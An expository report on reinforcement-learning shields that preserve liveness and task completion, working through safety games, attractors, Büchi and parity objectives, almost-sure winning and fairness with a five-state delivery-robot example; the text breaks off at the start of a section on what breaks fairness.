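# Reinforcement learning shields that preserve liveness and task completion

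## What is a shield, and how can a safe one leave the task undone?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that restricts or replaces an agent's actions at runtime to enforce a formal specification, which states precisely what may or must happen, for example "the robot never drives off the ledge". Engineers compute the shield in advance from this specification and a model of the agent's surroundings, then run it while the agent learns and usually afterwards. Most shields enforce safety, meaning that some bad event never happens. But a safe agent can still fail at its task, either by moving somewhere from which the task is impossible or by never completing it even though it remains possible. Shields that preserve liveness and task completion are designed to prevent these failures as well.

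Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

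To find such a policy, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of these actions may be harmful. Penalties help only partly, since the agent learns from them only after the harm has occurred. According to the survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, even an agent that has stopped exploring and follows its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe choices.

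### The delivery robot

A robot in a world of five states is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | wait | Depot |
| Depot | go | Hall |
| Hall | back | Depot |
| Hall | enter | Room |
| Hall | ahead | Goal |
| Hall | ledge | Crash |
| Goal | return | Depot |
| Room | (no way out) | Room |
| Crash | (no way out) | Crash |

The robot starts at Depot, and its moves always succeed. The door of Room locks behind the robot, so a run that enters Room stays there forever. A run that enters Crash also stays there forever. The task is to visit Goal again and again, and each visit counts as one delivery.

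### Pre-shields and post-shields

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that are too complex to verify. In one example, a traffic-light controller must never show green to both the highway and the farm road. Their shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step, because a running circuit cannot halt or wait to see what comes next. The controller and shield together must meet the properties (correctness), and the shield must change an output only when necessary, and then as little as possible (minimum interference). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018 and is the usual starting point for work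 on shielded learners.

Alshiekh and colleagues placed the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield, which they called "preemptive", gives the agent a list of allowed actions. A post-shield, which they called "post-posed", passes the agent's chosen action on or replaces it. If the specification forbids Crash and the robot is in Hall, a pre-shield lets it choose "back", "enter" or "ahead". A post-shield lets those three actions through and replaces "ledge" with one of them.

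Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the definitions in a more general form. Each action a in a state s has a risk, the probability of eventually breaking the specification if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as it can. With a tolerance δ, the two kinds of shield are

- pre-shield(s) = the set of actions a available in s with risk(s, a) ≤ δ;
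- post-shield(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise f(s, a), where f is a fallback rule that the user supplies.

The fallback may be the least risky action available, the safe action the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking. If no action meets the tolerance, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones. For the robot, δ is 0 and the risk of an action is either 0 or 1.

Each kind of shield can be converted into the other. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave alone, and turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing any choice not on the list. In practice, a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask over its actions, as several common ones do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even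 with a policy that has finished training, but it obscures which action earned the reward. Suppose the robot picks "ledge", the post-shield substitutes "back", and a reward arrives. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing "ledge" or crediting it with the reward that "back" earned. Under either rule the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

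In this report, "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" refer to whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active while the policy is still being computed and "post-shielding" for one that engineers attach at deployment.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definitions of safety and liveness that the field still uses. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. "Never visit Crash" is a safety property because once Crash appears in a sequence, nothing that follows can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence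 can be extended to a sequence in P. "Visit Goal again and again" is a liveness property because any finite sequence can be extended to one that keeps returning to Goal. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any specification can be split into a part of each kind, though one part may be trivial.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such properties. Two of its operators carry most of the weight here:

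- G p, "always p", holds if p is true at every step of the run;
- F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true at some step, now or later.

G and F can also be combined. G F p, "always eventually p", means that at every step p will hold at some later step, so p holds infinitely often. The robot's full specification is then G ¬Crash ∧ G F Goal, which means that it must never crash and must visit Goal infinitely often. The first conjunct alone is easy to satisfy, because a robot that never leaves Depot never crashes. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport makes the same observation about mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never run a critical piece of code at once. An algorithm satisfies this rule trivially if no process ever runs that code.

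Setting a deadline can replace a liveness requirement with a safety property. "Each delivery follows the last within ten steps" is a safety property because ten steps without a delivery violate it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. An engineer can add a step counter to the state and compute an ordinary safety shield. A round trip takes the robot three moves, which leaves seven steps to spare, and once the robot has used them up at Depot the shield would block "wait". Where a real deadline exists, this is probably the right approach. However, it makes the model larger, and someone has to choose the deadline. If the deadline is too short, no strategy can meet the specification. If it is very long, it adds many states and barely constrains the robot. Lamport gives the extreme example of asserting that something happens in less than a billion years, which is also a safety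 property. He regards liveness as a useful compromise between ignoring progress and working out exactly how long everything takes.

Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness allows a finite sequence of states to continue with any states, including ones the system can't reach. Under this definition, Depot, Hall, Room can continue with Goal, so "visit Goal again and again" counts as pure liveness. But on the robot's map, Room has no way out, so a robot that enters it can never reach Goal. When a model is available, a liveness property can therefore have a point of no return, and a shield can guard that point much as it guards the edge of a cliff.

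### Computing a safety shield

A shield must keep the agent out of every state from which disaster is unavoidable, because blocking only the last action before a disaster may be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To find these states, designers usually drop the probabilities from the MDP and treat it as a two-player game against the environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any of that action's possible outcomes. In this safety game, the agent wins a play if it never reaches an unsafe state. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds in the real environment, as long as the model includes everything that the real environment can do.

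The computation runs backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states.
2. Form Dᵢ₊₁ by adding to Dᵢ every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in Dᵢ.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing. Call the final set D, and let W be all the states outside D.
4. In each state of W, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

The set W is the winning region, the states from which the agent has a strategy that stays safe whatever the environment does. From a state added to D at stage i, the environment can force a visit to an unsafe state within i steps, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) recounts. With a finite number of states, the process must stop, and a careful implementation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The shield always has an action to allow inside W, because step 2 would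 have added to D any state where every action could lead into D.

The survey article gives the example of a drone flying over a grid in wind. From cell 4A, the wind can push the drone into a building in cell 5B on either of its sensible moves, north or east. The first round of the computation therefore adds 4A to D, although 4A itself contains no building. Flying east from the neighbouring cell 3A may land the drone in 4A, so the shield has to block that move as well, two steps before any possible impact.

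Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example shows how a shield plans ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. Opening the valve can therefore add as much as 6 litres before the controller can close it, if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. They computed this limit by solving a game with 602 states, which took less than a second, rather than writing it into the specification.

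A shield built this way is also as lenient as absolute safety permits. It blocks an action only if the opponent could force a violation after it, and so, as Heck and colleagues put it, an agent that already meets the specification never has an action blocked. (They also prove that this combination breaks down once the specification tolerates a small probability of disaster: no shield can then be both safe and maximally permissive.)

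For the delivery robot, the computation takes one round. D₀ contains only Crash. Depot, Hall and Goal each have an action that avoids Crash, and in Room the robot stays where it is, so no state is added to D. The winning region is Depot, Hall, Room and Goal, and the safety shield blocks only one action, "ledge".

### Trap and procrastination

With that shield in place, the robot can never crash, but it can walk into Room, and after that it will make no more deliveries. Room is a trap, a state from which no strategy can complete the task. The shield must allow the robot to enter because the shield is maximally permissive and Room is safe.

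Getting trapped can be likely, not just possible. Suppose the robot is new to its world and picks each allowed action with equal probability. In Hall it has three actions, and "back" only postpones the choice, so the robot ends up in Room half the time and at Goal half the time. After a delivery it returns to Depot and faces the same odds. On average it makes one delivery before the door locks for good.

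Rewards do not reliably steer an agent away from such dead ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with three regions. The first contains neither dangers nor goals, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small chance of disaster. An agent that starts out choosing at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes. If its estimates are slow to reflect the distant reward, the dead end may look attractive for a long time. Designers also commonly keep a shield's model small by dropping features that have no bearing on safety, which makes traps even harder to catch. For the drone, the survey article lists the goal's position among the features they may drop. A shield computed from that model contains no information about whether the agent can still reach the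 goal.

If the designer blocks "enter" too, every state the robot can reach has a route to Goal. The robot can still wait at Depot or shuttle between Depot and Hall forever. This is procrastination, in which the task remains possible at every step but the agent never completes it. Unlike the trap, procrastination has no step that a shield could identify as the mistake, because "go" and "ahead" still lead to a delivery even after a million waits.

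Even an agent that learns the best policy may put off its task forever. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, 0 for waiting, and an extra 3.2 for each arrival at Goal. A round of three moves then has a total reward of 0.2 before discounting. With γ = 0.9, a round that starts at Depot has a discounted return of −1 + 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.81 = 0.17, so the best policy is to deliver. With γ = 0.6, the return is −1 + 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.36 = −0.04, so the best policy is to wait at Depot forever.

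An agent with a safety shield can still learn to complete its task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield covered only the walls and bombs, so the robot had to learn the order of visits from the reward. It did, and faster than the unshielded robot. In another experiment, on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the result depended on how the shield was built into the learning process. The only version to find the best path was the one in which the agent submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrected choices. The other shielded versions settled on slower routes. A safety shield leaves task completion to the reward and the learning algorithm, which may work well but does not guarantee that the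 agent will finish the task.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees just the steps taken so far and can only stop a run when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor cannot enforce liveness, because a good event that has not happened yet may still happen later. A shield avoids this limit by using a model of what can follow and by choosing actions itself. Similarly, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* found that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some liveness properties.

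The two failures require different solutions. A shield can prevent the trap by keeping the agent inside a smaller region than the set of safe states. This region contains only the states from which the agent can still reach the goal without entering a forbidden state (a reach-avoid objective), or from which it can reach the goal infinitely often (a Büchi objective). For the robot, that means blocking "enter" as well as "ledge". Procrastination is harder to prevent because restricting the agent to a region cannot rule it out. Either the agent must eventually try every allowed action, or the shield must at some point force "go" and "ahead". The survey article points out that whenever the shield steps in, it may be too early, because the agent might have made the delivery by itself a little later.

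## How does a shield keep the goal reachable?

The safety computation works backwards from the states the agent must avoid. To keep the delivery robot out of Room as well, a shield needs a winning region for the task, which designers compute by working backwards from the target.

### Attractors and ranks

Consider first the simpler task of reaching Goal once without crashing, which is a reach-avoid objective. Let T be the set of target states and B the set of forbidden states, with no state in both. Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that action a may lead to from state s. As in the safety game, the environment picks which of them comes next. The computation collects the states from which the agent can force a visit to T:

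1. Let A₀ be T.
2. Form Aₖ₊₁ by adding to Aₖ every state outside B that has an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Aₖ.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing, and call the final set A.

The set A is the attractor of T. The rank of a state is the number k of the round in which it joined A, and states in T have rank 0. The rank equals the number of steps the agent needs to reach T in the worst case when playing optimally.

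Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) prove in the textbook *Games on Graphs* that the attractor is exactly the winning region. In a state of rank k + 1, the agent has an action whose outcomes all have rank k or less. If it always takes such an action, the rank falls at each step and the agent reaches the target within k + 1 steps. In a state outside A and B, every action has at least one outcome outside A, since otherwise the state would belong to A. The environment can keep picking those outcomes, so the agent either enters B or never reaches the target.

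For the robot, T contains Goal and B contains Crash. Hall joins in the first round because "ahead" leads to Goal, and Depot joins in the second because "go" leads to Hall. Room never joins because the robot can't leave it. The winning region W is therefore Depot, Hall and Goal. The shield applies the same rule as a safety shield, but with this smaller region.

| State | Rank | Allowed | Blocked |
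|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 2 | wait, go | |
| Hall | 1 | back, ahead | enter, ledge |
| Goal | 0 | return | |

A state's rank is based on the worst possible outcome. If "go" sometimes took the robot straight from Depot to Goal, Depot would still have rank 2, because the robot might end up in Hall instead.

An implementation can store only the winning region instead of a list of allowed actions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) describes a planner that does this and, when considering an action, checks whether the states that action may lead to are in the region.

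### Reaching the goal again and again

The robot's task is to visit Goal infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective, and an attractor alone may not be enough to ensure this. Suppose "return" led from Goal to Room instead of Depot. The attractor of Goal would still be Depot, Hall and Goal, but the robot would make one delivery and then be stuck. A target state is useful for a Büchi objective only if the agent can leave it and reach a target again.

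The following algorithm finds the states from which the agent can keep returning to the goal. It adds the forbidden set B to one of the two algorithms that Bertrand and colleagues give.

```
Y ← all states outside B
repeat
    Y_old ← Y
    X ← every target state in Y that has an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Y
    repeat
        add to X every state in Y that has an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ X
    until X stops growing
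    Y ← X
until Y = Y_old
return Y
```

The inner loop computes the attractor by growing X. The outer loop shrinks Y by discarding states from which the agent cannot force enough visits to the target. After i rounds, Y contains exactly the states from which the agent can force i visits, and one more step after the last visit, without entering B. When a round leaves Y unchanged, the agent can force a visit from anywhere in Y and then step back into Y, so it can repeat this forever. A set that an operation leaves unchanged is called a fixpoint, and this computation is a nested fixpoint because the one for X runs inside the one for Y.

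On the robot's original map, Y starts as Depot, Hall, Room and Goal. Goal is a useful target because "return" leads to Depot, which is in Y. The inner loop adds Hall and then Depot, but not Room, so the first round discards Room. The second round changes nothing, and the winning region is again Depot, Hall and Goal. On the altered map, where "return" leads into Room, the first round also discards Room. In the second round, Goal no longer has an action that stays in Y, so X starts empty and stays empty, and the algorithm correctly finds no winning states.

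### Parity games

A parity objective can express some tasks that a Büchi objective cannot. Suppose the robot has to keep delivering only if orders keep arriving at the depot. Each state has a priority, which is a number, and the agent wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. States where the robot delivers have priority 2, states where an order arrives have priority 1, and all others have priority 0. If deliveries go on forever, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the robot wins. If deliveries stop while orders keep coming, it is 1 and the robot loses. If both stop, it is 0 and the robot wins. A Büchi objective is the special case with priority 2 on the target states and 1 everywhere else.

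The classic recursive algorithm for solving a parity game is named after McNaughton and Zielonka. It is easiest to describe if we treat each pair of a state and a chosen action as a separate position where the environment moves. Let d be the highest priority in the game, and suppose d is even.

1. Compute the agent's attractor to the positions with priority d, and set it aside.
2. Solve the game on the remaining positions, which has at least one priority fewer.
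3. If the environment wins from none of the remaining positions, the agent wins everywhere. Either the run enters the attractor again and again, and then sees d infinitely often, or it eventually stays outside, where the agent follows its winning strategy for the smaller game.
4. If the environment does win from some set L, it also wins from L in the full game, because the agent has no move from outside its attractor into it. Compute the environment's attractor to L, give those positions to the environment, and solve the rest of the game from step 1.

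If d is odd, the two players swap roles. Every recursive call has fewer priorities or positions, so the process ends, though the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of priorities.

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that in reachability, Büchi and parity games, a player who can win has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. A shield for such a game therefore doesn't need to record how the agent got there.

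### From an LTL task to a game

Many LTL tasks depend on what has already happened. Suppose the robot has to make one delivery and then park in Room, so the specification is G ¬Crash ∧ F (Goal ∧ F Room). Entering Room before the delivery makes the task impossible to complete, but the robot must enter it afterwards, so no rule based only on the robot's location can handle both cases.

The standard remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run state by state and remembers just enough to judge it. Here three automaton states suffice, apart from the ban on Crash:

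- q₀, no delivery yet;
- q₁, delivered but not yet parked;
- q₂, delivered and then parked.

The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ when it reads Goal, and from q₁ to q₂ when it reads Room. The game then runs on the product, the set of pairs (s, q) of a robot state s and an automaton state q. If an action takes the robot from s to s′, it takes the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′), where q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q when it reads s′. The target is every pair that contains q₂, and the forbidden set is every pair that contains Crash.

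The product has fifteen pairs, nine of which the robot can reach from its start. The attractor computation gives rank 0 to (Room, q₂), 1 to (Hall, q₁), 2 to (Depot, q₁), 3 to (Goal, q₁), 4 to (Hall, q₀) and 5 to (Depot, q₀). The starting rank of 5 matches the length of the shortest plan: "go", "ahead", "return", "go", "enter". The pair (Room, q₀) is not in the attractor, so the shield blocks "enter" in Hall before the delivery and allows it afterwards. At runtime, the shield updates the automaton state after each move and looks up the current pair.

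The same construction works for every LTL formula and, more broadly, for every ω-regular objective, meaning any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. In general the result is a parity game whose priorities come from the automaton. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the agent can win the original game from a state exactly when it can win the product game from that state paired with the automaton's initial state. Alshiekh and colleagues built their safety shields the same way, using an automaton with only safe and unsafe states.

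The automaton must be deterministic, so that each run produces a single sequence of automaton states. A nondeterministic automaton may guess, for instance, that the robot will never visit Depot again, and the environment could then make that guess false. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, describes the classical route from LTL to games, in which removing the guesses is a separate step that can make the automaton much larger.

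### Sure and almost-sure winning

So far, we have treated the environment as an opponent that can choose any possible outcome. A strategy that wins against this opponent is surely winning, because every possible run succeeds. A strategy is almost-surely winning if it succeeds with probability one when outcomes follow the MDP's probabilities.

In an MDP, the states from which an agent can stay safe on every possible run are the same as those from which it can stay safe with probability 1. A safety violation shows up after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so a strategy that could violate safety does so with positive probability. The two sets of states can differ when the agent must reach a goal, because failing to reach it takes an infinite run, and an infinite run can be possible and still have probability zero.

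Suppose the door between Hall and Goal sticks, so that "ahead" takes the robot to Goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in Hall. If the environment controls the outcome, the door can stay shut forever, so the robot cannot force a delivery from Hall or Depot. If the outcomes are random, the probability that the first n attempts all fail is (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so a robot that keeps trying reaches Goal with probability one. Suppose instead that "ahead" leads to Goal half the time and to Room the other half. The robot cannot reach Goal from Room, so it cannot recover from a failed attempt by retrying. The table gives the regions for reaching Goal once.

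| Where "ahead" may lead | Sure region | Almost-sure region |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Depot, Hall, Goal | Depot, Hall, Goal |
| Goal or Hall | Goal | Depot, Hall, Goal |
| Goal or Room | Goal | Goal |

With the sticking door, no shield can guarantee sure winning for a robot that starts at Depot, because Depot lies outside the sure-winning region. Almost-sure winning is the natural choice if the attempts to open the door are independent. If the door instead sticks for the whole day on half of all days, retrying on those days is useless, and the model should treat the door as an opponent or include its condition in the state.

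The Büchi algorithm needs only one change to compute almost-sure regions. In the inner loop, replace the condition Post(s, a) ⊆ X with

- Post(s, a) ⊆ Y, and Post(s, a) contains at least one state of X.

An action now needs only some chance of bringing the agent closer to the target, and no chance of leaving Y. The algorithm applies to a reach-avoid objective if each target state is treated as one that the run never leaves. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) states this fixpoint, taken from earlier work, for games with both random moves and an opponent. For parity objectives, the paper uses a reduction by Chatterjee and colleagues that replaces each random position with a small group of ordinary ones, producing a parity game without randomness.

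On the map where "ahead" leads to Goal or Room, the first round discards Room but keeps Hall, because "ahead" might reach Goal and Room is still in Y during that round. The second round removes Hall and Depot too, because "ahead" might now leave Y and "back" brings the robot no closer to Goal. If the computation stopped after one round, the robot could avoid the trap forever but never attempt a delivery.

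The algorithm uses the probabilities only to see which outcomes are possible. Bertrand and colleagues give a short argument that this is enough for reachability. Let Y be the final set, n its number of states, and p the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. From every state in Y, the agent has a strategy that stays in Y and follows a path to the target of at most n steps, so it reaches the target within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. If it fails, it is still in Y and can try again. The probability that it fails k times in a row is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. For a Büchi objective, the agent starts again after each visit and so makes infinitely many visits with probability one. The algorithm also never discards a state from which some strategy succeeds with probability one, because such a strategy always has a path to the target and never risks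 entering a state from which no strategy can succeed with probability one.

The argument works for any positive transition probabilities, because they all make p positive. If the door opened once in a thousand attempts instead of once in two, the region would be the same, although the robot would need a thousand attempts on average. Carr and colleagues state that a reach-avoid shield for an agent that only partly observes its state is valid in the real environment if it was computed from a model with the right transitions, whatever positive probabilities the model gives them. However, the number of states has to be finite. For example, suppose a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … moves down with probability q and up otherwise. The walker reaches 0 with probability one if q is at least 1/2, but not if q is smaller, even though the possible transitions are the same.

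### What the shield guarantees

Let W be the full winning region of a Büchi or parity game, either sure or almost-sure. Suppose the agent starts in W, and the shield allows an action in state s exactly when Post(s, a) ⊆ W. Then three statements hold:

1. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action.
2. From every state the agent visits, a winning strategy exists.
3. The shield lets a finite history of states and actions through exactly when some winning strategy could have produced it.

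To prove statement 1, take a winning strategy from a state s in W, and let a be an action it may take first. Suppose a could lead to a state s′ outside W. No strategy wins from s′, and the steps before s′ can't change that, because whether a run satisfies a Büchi or parity objective doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run. In the sure case, the environment could pick s′ and then defeat the strategy. In the almost-sure case, the run would reach s′ with positive probability and then fail with positive probability. Either way the strategy would not be winning, which is a contradiction. Every outcome of a therefore lies in W, so the shield allows a.

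Statement 2 follows step by step, since the agent starts in W and allowed actions lead only to states in W.

The argument for statement 1 applies at every step of a winning strategy, so winning strategies take only allowed actions. This proves one direction of statement 3. For the other direction, we show that for any finite history the shield allows, some winning strategy can produce it. This strategy repeats the history's actions as long as the outcomes match, and switches to a winning strategy from the current state once an outcome differs or the history ends. By statement 2, a winning strategy always exists from that state, so the combined strategy wins.

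The same reasoning applies to reach-avoid objectives up to the first visit to the target. For the robot, the three statements mean that the shield removes the trap and blocks nothing else that could be part of a successful run. When outcomes are uncertain, the shield may block actions that could succeed by luck. On the map where "ahead" leads to Goal or Room, the robot has an even chance of delivering from Hall, but Hall is outside the winning region because no strategy can guarantee success from there. A designer who accepts even odds needs a shield with a risk tolerance, and the region then depends on the probabilities.

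Statements 1 and 2 can also hold for smaller regions, which helps when the full region is impractical to compute. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) distinguishes two properties of a set of states. A set is deadlock-free if every state in it has an action that is certain to stay inside the set. It is productive if it is deadlock-free and every state also has a path to the target using only such actions. The robot's safety region, which includes Room, is deadlock-free but not productive. Depot, Hall and Goal together are productive. The paper shows that any productive set is enough to keep almost-sure success possible, and its algorithm computes successively larger productive sets. Statement 3 is no longer guaranteed for a shield based on a smaller set, because the shield may block useful behaviour that the full region would allow.

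A robot can still procrastinate by waiting at Depot forever, because it never leaves W and its rank stays at 2. More generally, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) point out in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* that a winning strategy in a Büchi game must both stay in the winning region and keep making progress towards the target.

Because of Statement 3, no choice of region can close this gap without also blocking successful runs. A winning strategy can wait any finite number of times before the robot sets off. A shield that allows all such strategies has to allow "wait" every time, so it also allows the robot to wait forever. A shield could instead allow only actions that bring the robot closer to its next delivery. This would guarantee deliveries, but the robot would have exactly one allowed action in each state ("go", "ahead" and "return") and nothing left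 to learn.

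## When is keeping the goal reachable enough?

A shield that keeps the robot in its winning region can rely on the agent's own exploration to reach the target. A robot that keeps trying every allowed action will sooner or later take "go" and then "ahead". Carr and colleagues state a theorem that, with a reach-avoid shield, every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the target with probability one. They call a policy fair if, in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions ε-greedy exploration as one way to be fair. The agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

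### Why a fair agent arrives

The proof is easiest for an agent that gives every allowed action a probability of at least ε at every step. As in the earlier argument for almost-sure regions, some strategy reaches the target within n steps with probability at least pⁿ, where n is now the number of states in the winning region W. A fair agent may not follow that strategy, but at each step it picks the strategy's action with probability at least ε, so it reaches the target within each block of n steps with probability at least (εp)ⁿ. The shield keeps the agent in W after a failed block, so the agent eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

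Suppose the delivery robot picks uniformly at random among its allowed actions. It can reach Goal from Depot in two steps, and each block of two steps reaches Goal with probability at least 1/4, so the robot needs at most eight steps on average. The exact average is six.

Junges and colleagues proved the theorem first, and their proof does not use a fixed ε. With probability one, a finite random process eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. Under a fair policy, each of these states has a path to the target, so the set must contain the target.

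Both arguments hold only if the shield leaves such a path open. A shield that allowed only "wait" at Depot would keep the robot in W and fit the definition of a shield in both papers, but even a fair robot would never leave Depot. A shield that allows every action that stays in W avoids this problem.

The theorem extends to Büchi objectives, because the robot is still in W after each delivery and the argument starts again.

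### Playing against an opponent

The argument also covers turn-based games in which an opponent sees the agent's action and then picks the outcome. Let W now be the sure-winning region, where each state has a rank, the number of steps the agent needs in the worst case. Suppose a fair agent never reached the target. Let k be the lowest rank among the states it visits infinitely often. In a state of rank k, the agent infinitely often takes an action that lowers the rank whatever the opponent does. Since there are finitely many states, it must visit some state of lower rank infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of k. The opponent can therefore delay a fair agent but cannot stop it. (The argument does not apply to the sticking door, which puts Depot outside the sure-winning region.)

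This works for all upward-closed objectives, meaning those where a winning run would still win if it visited additional states infinitely often. "Visit Goal infinitely often" is upward-closed, because visiting other states as well doesn't stop a run from winning. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, proved that a player who can win an upward-closed objective with probability one can do so by randomising, without any memory, even in games with both an opponent and random moves.

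Randomness can replace memory here. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two rooms from a central hall and must visit both infinitely often. A deterministic robot must remember which room it visited last, but one that chooses at random succeeds with probability one without memory. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an example of this kind. Every upward-closed objective is a conjunction of Büchi objectives, so the argument for fair agents applies to each one.

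### Tasks that require the agent to stop

Fairness is not enough if the agent must eventually stop doing something. Suppose the robot has to park at Depot for good. The specification is G ¬Crash ∧ F G Depot, where F G p ("eventually always p") means that p holds forever from some step on. The winning region is again Depot, Hall and Goal, because the robot can return to Depot from any of them. At Depot the shield allows both "wait" and "go". A fair robot that keeps returning to Depot takes "go" infinitely often, so it never parks for good.

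This task can be written as a parity objective in which Depot has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1. Fairness is therefore not always enough for parity objectives or LTL tasks.

The robot fails because it randomises over everything the shield allows, not because it randomises at all. Chatterjee and colleagues also showed that in MDPs, every Muller objective has an optimal strategy that is randomised and memoryless. Muller objectives cover any condition on the set of states a run visits infinitely often. For the parking task, one such strategy always picks "wait" at Depot. In games against an opponent, a randomised strategy may also need memory. Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, determined how much memory each Muller objective requires. In the paper's running example, randomising reduces the requirement from four memory states to two.

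A designer can sometimes restate the task. For example, if the robot had a "switch off" action at Depot, "eventually switch off" would be a reach-avoid objective, and fairness would again be enough.

### How long "eventually" can take

Carr and colleagues note that their guarantee sets no upper bound on the number of steps. Reaching the goal can take a very long time even in a small world. Suppose the goal is six forward moves away, the agent moves forward with probability 0.1 at each step, and any other move sends it back to the start. The shield blocks nothing because every mistake is reversible.

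Let Tₖ be the expected number of steps until the agent has made k forward moves in a row. After k − 1 of them, it makes one more move, and with probability 0.9 it has to start over:

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 1 + 0.9 Tₖ, so Tₖ = 10(Tₖ₋₁ + 1).

Starting from T₀ = 0, this gives 10, 110, 1,110, 11,110, 111,110 and finally T₆ = 1,111,110. At one move per second, the agent needs almost thirteen days on average for a trip that could take six seconds. A seventh move would raise the average to about 11.1 million steps.

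Researchers use tasks like this to test exploration methods. In the DeepSea-style benchmark in *DARLING* (2026), for example, a mistake sends the agent back to the start of a chain. A learning agent can shorten later trips, but if the only reward is at the goal, it has nothing to learn from until it gets there once by luck.

*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) studies when random exploration is fast enough. In "combination lock" tasks, for a very long time the actions that look best undo the agent's progress, so ε-greedy exploration does no better than purely random moves and probably does worse. Random exploration takes only polynomial time if the actions are locally symmetric, meaning each move from one state to another can be paired with an equally likely move back. Most grid worlds have this property. A robot that can undo its steps one at a time is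 therefore much better off than one that loses all its progress at once.

A shield with a deadline limits how long the agent can take to reach the goal, and Carr and colleagues note that designers can limit the cost of reaching it in the same way.

### What breaks fairness in practice

Junges and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise over all actions. This is true of an agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate, but many agents don't explore this way.

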